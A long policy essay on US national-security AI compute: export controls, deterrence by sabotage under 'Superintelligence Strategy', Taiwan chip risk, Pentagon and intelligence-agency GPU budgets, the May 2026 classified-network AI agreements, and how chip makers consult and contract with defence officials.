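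Parrack takes this line of thought furthest, arguing that a ninefold advantage in compute amounts to roughly nine times as many AI workers, enough to field several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. That is plausible in computer security, where the attackers, the defenders and what they fight over are all software. It is a stretch elsewhere, because nine times as many AI analysts cannot make up for a shortage of missiles or satellites, and a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a data centre in Virginia.

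Falling costs also weaken the argument, at least for tasks that stay the same. If the cost of a given task drops 13-fold a year, a modest cluster can soon do work that used to need an enormous one. Agencies will probably respond by attempting harder tasks, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 already describes demand as "surging". But the U.S. government's own Action Plan says slow adoption limits AI's benefits more than any lack of AI tools does. Trump's memorandum calls for "adequate access" to computing but doesn't quantify it. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't help in choosing between 10,000 extra chips and a million.

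### Can a government deny compute to its rivals?

Governments could in principle deny rivals AI chips, because so few companies make them. Whether US export controls have slowed Chinese developers is much disputed. The more basic question is how much hardware a rival would have to go without before denial made a difference.

Anthropic's disclosure allows a rough calculation. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training, and large training runs often achieve about 40% of that. At this rate, 30,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in a little over three months. Those chips would make up about 0.2% of the AI compute that the world had in January 2026, and China already has far more than that. Export controls therefore can't stop a large country from carrying out a training run of this size if it knows how and still has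 even a few per cent of the world's chips. The forum user backslashN similarly calls the disclosure bad news for proposed AI treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters.

Denying a rival compute can still limit how many experiments it runs and how many people or soldiers its models serve. The evidence on algorithms weakens these advantages of compute the least, so export controls are easier to justify as a way to slow a rival down than as a way to keep it out.

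It is weaker still against small groups. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to track them closely enough to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, a data company with defence contracts. Their comparison is flawed because physics determines roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year. A group with a stolen model would also need very few chips to run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses this second problem by pairing chip controls with measures to protect model weights and to stop AI companies' customers from misusing their products.

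### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is better known for its proposal about how great powers would restrain each other. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the possibility of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The first country to build it could dominate all the others if it kept control of it, and any country that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to stop such a project before it finished.

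Rivals would also have the means to stop a government from gaining an AI monopoly. They could start with spying, then move to covert sabotage of training runs or chip factories, open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and finally missiles. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Any government that tried for a monopoly should therefore expect its rivals to wreck the attempt, and might decide not to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. It rejects a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence on the same grounds, since China could watch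 the project by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed.

The nuclear comparison is weak in several ways. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening revenge for an attack that everyone would notice. A state sabotaging an AI project would have to act before its rival had done any harm, based on a guess about how close the rival was to a breakthrough. A wrong guess could start a war over an ordinary commercial product. The damage might not last either, because algorithms and weights are easy to copy and the researchers would still know how to rebuild the model. The plan also works only if the dangerous projects are large enough to find. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI-assisted inspections for a "far future" in which development takes less compute or is less centralised. That future looks fairly close, since algorithms are improving sixfold a year and frontier models already take fewer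 than 10^26 operations to train.

Proposals for making the standoff safer include agreed steps of escalation, inspections, and data centres built far from cities. These would reduce the danger of a mistake, but they need considerable cooperation between governments that are threatening to sabotage each other. If the theory is even partly right, it also raises a problem for the three White House documents, because a country that gathers its compute into a few giant sites for national security makes that compute easier to attack.

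### What if Taiwan's factories stopped?

The argument about Taiwan depends least on who is right about algorithms. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop TSMC's production, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make its own advanced AI chips. The same worry presumably explains Trump's demand for a supply chain that an enemy cannot cut.

A blockade would affect computing power gradually. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the Pentagon would have as much compute on the first day as on the day before, but growth would stop. Anthropic's compute spending has been rising fourfold a year, and a laboratory with similar plans would have perhaps a quarter of the compute it had expected after a year.

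An interruption to chip production in Taiwan would probably hurt China less than the United States. Huawei has only a small share of the market, but SMIC can make chips without Taiwan as long as it can get memory and replacement parts for its machines. As an illustration, if Chinese compute doubled every year while American compute stood still, a ninefold US lead would disappear in a little over three years. Both assumptions are crude, but the example suggests that the leader would be hurt most because it has the most growth to lose.

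This is the strongest of the four arguments, and it calls for a different remedy from the others. Building foundries outside Taiwan would reduce the risk, but buying more accelerators for the armed forces or selling fewer to China would do almost nothing about it.

### How far does the comparison with oil hold?

Oil is a natural comparison, since modern economies and armies both depend on it, a few countries produce much of it, and exporters have used embargoes as a weapon. Trump's Action Plan also treats compute like a commodity, calling for spot and forward markets in which a buyer could pay for capacity now or fix a price for later. Today, a company that needs a lot of compute must often sign a long contract with a hyperscaler.

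But unlike oil, which is used up when burned, a chip works for years. So a chip embargo takes effect gradually, as the rival's equipment falls behind, whereas an oil embargo can ground aircraft within weeks. A country also can't create oil deposits, but it can build a foundry at home if it has enough money, skilled engineers and time, so it can at least end its dependence on Taiwan.

Chips are also much easier to use from a distance than fuel, which has to be delivered to the army that uses it. A developer in one country can rent accelerators in another and receive the results over the internet. Blocking shipments of chips therefore may not block access to compute. To block access, a government has to regulate cloud companies as well as exporters.

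The comparison with oil fails most clearly on stockpiling. The United States has kept crude oil in underground salt caverns since the 1970s, and it can still refine that oil decades later. A warehouse full of accelerators would lose much of its value in a few years. Google's TPUv7 already does more than twice as much work as the H100, which is about three years older, and three more years will presumably widen the gap. Better algorithms let an H100 do more useful work today than when it was new, but a rival's newer chips benefit from them too. A stored chip is also no use in an emergency without a building, a power supply and a network. The closest equivalent to a strategic reserve of compute would be accelerators already running in commercial data centres, under contracts that let the Pentagon take them over in a war. The Action Plan's proposal for priority access comes close to that.

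## How much AI computing power do defence and intelligence agencies have?

How much commercial capacity the Pentagon would need to borrow in a war depends on how much it already has. The US government does not publish how many accelerators its defence and intelligence agencies own or rent. Outsiders have to estimate the total from budget requests, a few contracts and a handful of named machines, which show much more about what officials want to buy than about what they have.

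### The machines in public view

The largest publicly known machine for US national security work is El Capitan, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore. It has about 44,000 AMD accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Their combined computing power equals about 0.3% of the AI compute the world had in January 2026. The laboratory bought the machine mainly for physics simulations, which need more precise arithmetic than AI does.

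The Pentagon's best-publicised AI machine is tiny by comparison. In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in California, launched an Nvidia DGX GB300, a single liquid-cooled rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Nvidia donated it, and *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the gift went through the school's foundation, which avoided the usual competitive bidding. *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer* (Edwards, 2026) traces the project to a research agreement the school and Nvidia signed in December 2024. Staff and students plan to use the machine for research on subjects such as weather and cybersecurity, and it will not support live operations.

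This rack appears to be the first of its kind that the US military is publicly known to have, though cloud companies had been installing the same type for about a year by then. Stanciuc calls it the most powerful supercomputer the Pentagon has, which is hard to believe because the department has bought large research computers for decades and doesn't list its classified ones.

### The Pentagon's $46 billion request

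In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the department's existing GPU clusters as "fragmented" and "disconnected", and calls buying them ad hoc unsustainable. The department wants a central core for training models, and regional centres in the United States and abroad next to the headquarters that run military operations. Units in the field would get smaller systems in containers. The government would own most of this, but some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

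The Office of the Secretary of Defense would receive $29.5 billion of the $46 billion total for a project called AI Arsenal, which would build secure data centres at several sites and fill them with GPUs. The other $16.5 billion would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks. DISA would spend $4.2 billion on equipment and $12.3 billion on operations and maintenance.

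The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) gives no number of GPUs for AI Arsenal. It lists only $135 million to $438 million a year in planned spending from 2028 to 2031 for the budget line that covers AI Arsenal and several other programmes. Officials may not have decided on their later requests, but chips bought in 2027 will be ageing by 2030, and replacing them would cost far more than the planned amounts. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, a Pentagon official who was asked about the timeline replied that the infrastructure would be essential to AI across the whole federal government.

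Congress approves most defence spending as discretionary funding in annual spending bills, but the entire $46 billion is in a separate $350 billion request for mandatory funding. The administration hoped to pass that request in a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* noted in mid-2026 that no such bill existed and warned that DISA might get little or none of the money. The House Appropriations Committee had fully funded the agency's ordinary request, which did not include the $16.5 billion.

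*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reported in July that senior Republicans had played down the chances of a reconciliation bill. By then the White House had sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request, mostly to cover the war with Iran and replace munitions. The item closest to AI was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail. Lackey works for a company that sells AI planning software to the military, so he has a commercial interest in calling for more AI money, but his doubts about the bill rest on the legislators' own statements. The $46 billion is better evidence of what the Pentagon thinks it needs than of what it will have.

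DISA has a smaller sum under contract, a $931 million agreement announced in November 2025 to modernise its data centres and connect them with commercial clouds. The agreement covers general computing, so it is unclear how much of the money will pay for accelerators.

### The intelligence agencies' $9 billion

Less is known about the intelligence agencies' request because it is secret. The most detailed account is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprinted New York Times article from May 2026 that relies on unnamed current and former officials. Part of the $9 billion is for facilities that can house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, a "superchip" that combines an ordinary processor with GPUs. The officials named the CIA and the NSA among the agencies short of these chips, but did not give each agency's share or the fiscal year. The administration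 was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner.

| Amount | For whom | Fiscal year | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29.5 billion (AI Arsenal) | Office of the Secretary of Defense | 2027 | Requested; no bill by mid-2026 |
| $16.5 billion | DISA | 2027 | Requested; no bill by mid-2026 |
| $9 billion | Intelligence agencies, shares secret | Not public | White House approved it by May 2026; Congress had not |
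| $800 million | Intelligence agencies, shares secret | Not public | Administration was moving the money in May 2026 |

The first two rows add up to the Pentagon's $46 billion. Adding the $9 billion could count some spending twice, because the NSA belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, and the Pentagon describes its request as a joint investment with other agencies.

### Why can't agencies simply rent more?

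An intelligence agency can rent ordinary cloud capacity only for unclassified work. Its classified networks never connect to the public internet, to keep out remote hackers. The accelerators on those networks must therefore sit in data centres physically separate from commercial ones.

Inspectors would also have to accredit AI Arsenal's data centres as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs) before anyone could use them for intelligence material. SCIFs are rooms or whole buildings designed to keep out spies and listening devices. The technicians who install and repair the machines generally need security clearances, which can take many months.

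Many older data centres lack the power supply and coolant pipes that newer chips need. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts, more than ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and needs liquid cooling because fans can't remove that much heat. The agencies run most of their classified AI on AWS, Amazon's cloud division, but had not set aside enough money in earlier years for AWS to build suitable sites. Even if Congress approved the $9 billion immediately, AWS and other providers would need considerable time to build them.

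Agencies could move some work to unclassified networks, where newer chips are available. Former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets, presumably because even an analyst's questions can reveal what an agency is looking for. Commercial capacity is also scarce. Anthropic has had outages and at times rationed access to its models at peak hours.

### How the shortage kept Anthropic's model at the NSA

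The shortage also limited which models the agencies could use. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Grace Blackwell chips, so the CIA, the NSA and other agencies on classified clouds struggled even to test those versions. Anthropic's Mythos ran best on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation, which the agencies already had.

The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model. By May 2026 the company and the government were finalising a classified contract. It left out the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of the technology, which had started the dispute with Anthropic, and barred the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. White House officials did not think the spy agencies needed the broader wording, since the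 law already restricts what they can collect on Americans.

The exception was probably made for more than one reason, although The Philadelphia Inquirer presents it as a way around the chip shortage. Mythos was also reputed to be exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is close to the NSA's core work. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA either, so the agency would have needed a new agreement as well as new chips to switch. Still, the older hardware limited the government's choice of models, which must have helped Anthropic in the negotiations.

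### What would $9 billion buy?

Stanciuc reports one estimate that the Naval Postgraduate School's rack is worth about $15 million, a figure that neither Nvidia nor the school has confirmed. At that price:

$9 billion ÷ $15 million = 600 racks

600 racks × 72 = 43,200 GPUs

The 43,200 Blackwell Ultra GPUs would be close to the number of accelerators in El Capitan. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so together they would equal roughly 108,000 H100s, or 0.7% of the world's AI compute in January 2026.

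A reasonable range for the real number is 20,000 to 160,000 GPUs. Some of the $9 billion is for buildings, power and cooling, and if those took half, the rest would buy only 21,600 GPUs. But $15 million a rack works out at about $208,000 per GPU, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The rack estimate may include storage, software and support, or it may be too high. At $4 million a rack, which allows $40,000 for each GPU and about $1 million for everything else, the full $9 billion would buy 162,000 GPUs.

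Even the top of that range is small compared with the largest commercial plans. In July 2026 Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee that would let OpenAI lease a data centre campus in Ohio. Chip purchases for the site could reach $350 billion, according to *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026). That is 39 times the intelligence agencies' request, and at $15 million a rack it would buy about 1.7 million GPUs. Neither this purchase nor the agencies' was certain at the time. The Ohio site is federally owned, and the commerce secretary was helping to decide which AI company would get its electricity.

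The agencies don't need as much computing power as OpenAI to run finished models. If each of the 600 racks ran one copy of a frontier model, and each copy served many analysts at once, the $9 billion would support a large number of analysts. But it would cover little of what an agency would need to train its own frontier model or keep thousands of AI agents working around the clock.

### The roadmap in NSPM-11

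In section 4(b) of NSPM-11, Trump told his science adviser and budget director to draw up a roadmap for giving agencies enough computing power. They had to work with the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA. The roadmap should include new high-security AI computing facilities and a test range where agencies can try out AI systems for national security work.

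The White House allowed 90 days for the roadmap, making it due on 3 September 2026. Trump did not order officials to publish it, so outsiders may not know whether they met the deadline. He also made the facilities and test range "subject to the availability of appropriations", so even if the roadmap is finished, Congress would still have to provide the money for a data centre.

The computing shortage also limits what another of Trump's orders can achieve. Section 4(a) gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing rules so that they could get the newest models quickly from several companies. Faster contracts won't help much if a classified network lacks the chips to run the models.

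### Facilities that companies would build

AWS may solve part of the problem with its own money. In 2025, Amazon announced a $50 billion expansion of its government cloud. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the 100,000 Nvidia GPUs AWS plans for federal work will serve agencies at Impact Level 6 and above. Impact Level 6 is the Pentagon's label for networks that hold secret data. The 100,000 GPUs are more than twice the number that the $9 billion would buy at $15 million a rack. AWS has not said how many are for intelligence agencies or when the first will be ready.

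This arrangement lets officials pay rent each year without having to persuade Congress to fund construction, but AWS remains the owner. The Pentagon wants AI Arsenal partly because the government would own the infrastructure. However, AWS already has a programme under way, while AI Arsenal had no funding as of mid-2026.

### The Energy Department's Genesis Mission

Trump also told the energy secretary to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, a programme he launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Energy Department had announced several large machines in October. The biggest, Solstice, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and a smaller one, Equinox, is to have 10,000.

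These numbers rival anything planned for the spy agencies, but Argonne mostly does unclassified science, so its machines would be little use to an analyst working with classified files. Mission, a system planned for Los Alamos with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, is intended for classified nuclear weapons work. A single total for "federal GPUs" would therefore be misleading, because an agency can use another's machines only if its data is allowed on them.

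### Private data centres on military land

The armed forces are also offering land to data centre developers. An Army call for ideas from industry drew 200 proposals (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*). In November 2026 the Army invited developers to lease land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. It wants them to build power plants too, and will not consider proposals for a data centre alone.

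Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, describes the Army's plan for private data centres as a way to strengthen the military's AI tools. The Army's announcement, which he quotes, describes "commercial" data centres on long leases and includes no commitment that the Army will get any of the computing. Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reported in June that the House defence spending bill would require scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases.

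The Air Force has a similar leasing scheme and is more explicit about who would use the chips. Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* describes Air Force use of the data centres as "not currently contemplated". Any part of the service that wanted some of the computing power would have to negotiate a separate agreement with the owner.

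## How do defence officials consult and contract with chip makers?

Defence agencies get most of their accelerators through companies such as AWS or Dell, so they often have no contract with the chip's designer. Officials and chip makers still consult each other and make deals in several other ways.

| Channel | Who takes part | What passes between them | What the public can see | What binds them |
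|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases through cloud companies and system builders | Agencies and sellers; the chip maker supplies the seller | Money for computing | Main contract, rarely the chip orders | Contract with the seller |
| Research and prototype agreements | Pentagon offices and companies | Money, technical goals, test results | Value and purpose, rarely the text | Terms negotiated case by case |
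| Agreements of May 2026 | Pentagon and eight companies | AI for classified networks | Names and a few terms | Mostly unpublished terms |
| Advisory boards | Outside experts, including executives | Advice | Most meetings and reports | Ethics and disclosure law |
| Detachment 201 | Executives serving as reserve officers | Part-time advice | Names and ranks | Military and ethics law |
| Lobbying | Companies, associations, officials | Requests and arguments | Spending and topics | Disclosure law |
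| Access to the president | Chief executives and the president | Requests and promises | Whatever either side publishes | Usually nothing enforceable |

Chip makers also deal with officials over security partnerships with the NSA, government shareholdings such as the one in Intel, and export licences, which the Pentagon helps to review.

### Buying through other companies

Since December 2022 the Pentagon has bought much of its cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a set of contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A military office describes the computing it needs, the four companies can bid, and the winner provides the capacity from its own data centres. The chip maker Nvidia is not a party to these contracts, so the Pentagon's terms on security or price affect it only if the cloud company includes them in its own chip orders.

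Military units also buy whole machines. Dell and Supermicro sell ordinary servers, while smaller companies put commercial GPUs into toughened computers for aircraft, ships and vehicles. *Pentagon classified AI push expected to drive demand for rugged embedded computing* predicts more orders for toughened computers, but it appeared in Military & Aerospace Electronics, a trade magazine for the companies that would sell them, so the forecast may be optimistic. The arrangement suits Nvidia because the system builder deals with heat, vibration and limited power, so Nvidia can sell the military much the same chip it sells everyone else.

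### Prototype agreements and the Defense Innovation Unit

Ordinary federal purchasing rules put off many commercial companies, which may have to open their accounts to government auditors and give the government rights in their technology. Congress therefore lets the Pentagon sign "other transaction" agreements, in which the two sides negotiate these terms for each agreement. Officials can use them to pay for research or a prototype. If officials held a competition for the prototype and the prototype works, they can usually give the same company a production contract without another competition.

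A "nontraditional" defence contractor must normally play a significant part in a prototype agreement, or else the companies must pay at least a third of the cost. A company is legally "nontraditional" if it has not recently done defence work under the government's full cost-accounting rules. Size is irrelevant, so a company worth trillions of dollars can qualify.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, specialises in these agreements. It publishes a short description of a military problem, asks companies for a brief pitch, and aims to sign a prototype agreement within about three months. This works well for a start-up with a nearly finished drone or piece of software, but less well for leading-edge chips, which take years to design and need large commercial orders to pay for them.

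Other Pentagon offices have used the same kind of contract with chip makers. In 2021 officials brought Intel's foundry business into a programme called RAMP-C, which paid for companies, later including Nvidia, to try designing chips for Intel's newest process. On its own, the Pentagon could never have ordered enough chips to support that process, but it could help commercial customers test it.

The public usually learns the maximum value of such an agreement and little else. OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Anthropic, Google and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling in summer 2025.

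### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX had by then merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Reflection, a start-up founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not yet released a model. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, and Level 7 is the label for the most sensitive systems.

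It is unclear how firm these eight agreements were, but they probably ranged from working contracts to promises to negotiate. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes all eight companies' AI as approved for both levels, but a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some companies were still finalising the details. Officials first named seven companies and added Oracle a few hours later. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had full authorisation to work on classified networks. A Reflection spokeswoman, quoted by TechSpot, called her company's deal a "shared understanding" and "a first step". The Pentagon gave no start dates and did not disclose how much, if anything, it would pay.

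The only condition the Pentagon announced was that it would put the technology to "lawful operational use". Anthropic had wanted its contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it lost its place on the classified networks over this. Some of the companies that did sign appear to have obtained softer versions of the same limits:

- **OpenAI** confirmed that its agreement was the one it had announced about two months earlier. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that it commits to "human responsibility for the use of force" and confines OpenAI's classified work to cloud networks, which would keep its models off computers in the field. OpenAI then added a ban on domestic surveillance using commercially obtained data, according to The Information.
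- **Google** agreed to "any lawful government purpose". The contract discourages use in domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. This comes from Fudan University, which summarises a Reuters story about another outlet's reporting, so the exact wording is uncertain.
- **One unnamed company** secured language on human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and on respect for constitutional rights. Finley and O'Brien (2026), in *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, attribute this to a person familiar with the agreement.

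Oracle (2026) repeated the "lawful use" wording in its announcement. Redmondmag (2026) reports that Microsoft declined to comment and Nvidia had no immediate comment. Nvidia's terms remain unknown.

These limits are hard to enforce. A company generally can't watch what happens on a classified network, and Google apparently cannot object to an operation that officials consider lawful. TechSpot reports that the Defense Department has answered such worries by saying that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are already illegal. Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat, disputes this in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, pointing out that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. She asks him for the full text of all eight agreements, an explanation of any differences between them, and the criteria for choosing the companies. Two months after the announcement,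 Congress had received almost none of this.

### What Nvidia supplies

Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, its family of AI models, according to TechSpot. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that it was unclear which products any of the contracts covered, but Nvidia's other government work makes TechSpot's account plausible.

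Nemotron models are open, so anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. This is useful on a network with no internet connection. Nvidia also can't withdraw a model after a dispute, as the supplier of a rented model might. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has made open models a priority partly because he wants an American alternative to China's.

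Nvidia can supply the models, software and hardware for the same system. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes an arrangement in which Palantir, a data analysis company with many defence contracts, adapts Nvidia's Nemotron models for government agencies and runs them on Nvidia hardware in isolated data centres. Nvidia also offers software to support the models. Palantir's software controls who can see which data, and each agency keeps the weights of any model it trains. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes similar work for a Defense Department customer that wants to speed up intelligence tasks. Both accounts come from companies describing their own products.

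The models run on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Engineers have written AI software for CUDA for well over a decade, and moving that software to another company's chips can take considerable work. Nvidia can afford to give its models away because they bring in customers for its hardware. An agency that adopts Nemotron depends less on OpenAI or Google, but probably more on Nvidia.

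### Advisory boards

Executives can also advise the government as members of formal boards. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, such a board needs a public charter and a balanced membership. It must announce its meetings in advance and open them to the public, except when members discuss classified or commercially secret matters. Members from industry usually become "special government employees". They confidentially report their finances to ethics officials and must stay out of specific decisions, such as contract awards, that would affect them or their employer financially. They can still give general advice that would benefit their whole industry.

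Congress created the influential National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its fifteen members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four companies are among the eight suppliers of May 2026. The commission held many of its early meetings in private, until a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the open-meetings law applied to it. In 2021 it urged the government to spend heavily on chip manufacturing and stay at least two generations ahead of China.

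Chip designers can advise the president more directly through the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump appointed Nvidia's Jensen Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, to the council in March 2026. It covers much more than defence.

The 1972 law has large gaps. It exempts committees that advise the CIA or the director of national intelligence, and it doesn't apply when a single company gives its own views in a private meeting. Much consultation takes that form, and Trump has asked for more of it. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in NSPM-11 he told the FBI and the intelligence director's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies.

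### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. It put them in a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise it on adopting technology faster. The four were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI start-up. None of them worked for a chip maker, though Meta and OpenAI are among the largest users of accelerators.

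The four agreed to serve about 120 hours a year and did not have to complete ordinary basic training. Military law and federal conflict-of-interest rules apply to them on duty, and the Army promised to keep them away from decisions involving their employers. That deals with the most obvious conflict, but an officer may still help his employer without discussing a contract, by persuading the Army to use far more AI. Advisory board members may do the same, but outsiders can usually read a board's recommendations. No law like the one covering those boards requires the Army to publish Detachment 201's recommendations.

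### Lobbying and industry associations

Chip makers lobby individually and through associations. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, campaigned for the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The National Defense Industrial Association brings officials together with military suppliers of all kinds. These groups are most effective when their members agree, as they do on subsidies.

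Companies that employ lobbyists must report every quarter how much they spent, which issues they raised and which agencies they contacted. They do not have to name the officials or describe what they asked for. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work, so a chief executive rarely has to register.

Companies also meet officials at their own events. Nvidia (2026) advertised its Washington conference, held from 30 November to 3 December, to policymakers and public sector staff as well as engineers. Dille (2026) reports that Jensen Huang made a surprise appearance and called for a stronger partnership with the government. He also urged the industry to put national security first, as Nvidia faced growing scrutiny in Washington.

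### The White House lunch of 29 September 2026

Chief executives who can speak to the president have less need of these channels. On 29 September 2026 Trump held a closed lunch at the White House for 31 guests, including Huang and Su, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson as guests, and AFP adds White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. None of these four works for the Pentagon, but neither report gives a full guest list.

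Trump, Huang and the leaders of five AI developers signed an accord that day. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of each company's board to review the results. They also agreed to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty under the accord itself. Its published terms concern the safety of AI models, and the reports mention none about supplying chips to the military.

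Trump posted the accord and the seating chart online, but the conversation stayed private, so Huang's influence is hard to measure. AFP describes Huang as one of Trump's advisers on AI. He had played down fears of runaway AI, while Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for more time to make it safe. Trump promised that same day never to "stifle" the technology. That was close to Huang's position, but Trump also had his own economic and political reasons for taking it.

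Political donations make such access look worse. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. Federal law bars government contractors from donating to such committees, but their executives can give their own money. The Straits Times does not mention any donation by the head of a chip maker.

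### Do these channels give companies too much power?

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) argues that the Pentagon's problem with big technology companies began long before AI. In the Second World War, officials set prices, allocated scarce materials and told industry what to make. From the late 1970s, the government handed more and more development to private companies and lost much of its own ability to build, maintain and even buy technology. It expected competition to lower costs, but the defence industry shrank to a few dominant firms after the Cold War.

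Toh and Mullins's main example is the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to choose targets. Google worked on the original project but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and now owns the platform, which it licenses to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. They argue that a military that rents its AI has little power to inspect or change the models and data behind decisions about whom to attack, and may find it hard to leave its supplier. They cite a Navy cloud system that would need rebuilding before it could move off Microsoft's Azure.

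This criticism fits software better than chips. An agency that buys an accelerator owns it outright, and Nvidia has no say in which targets the chip helps to select. A chip maker's power comes from deciding what to design, which customers to supply first and how much to charge.

The conflict-of-interest case is less developed. Warren asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had no public model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, which has invested in Reflection. Warren offered no evidence of such a discussion. But as long as the selection criteria are secret, the Pentagon can't easily show that it chose Reflection on merit.

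### Is industry the only source of expertise?

Defenders of close ties reply that the government has to consult these companies because nobody else has the knowledge. This is largely true for leading-edge chips. The Pentagon's own efforts, from VHSIC to the trusted foundries, fell behind commercial manufacturers, and no agency could design a rival to Nvidia's Blackwell.

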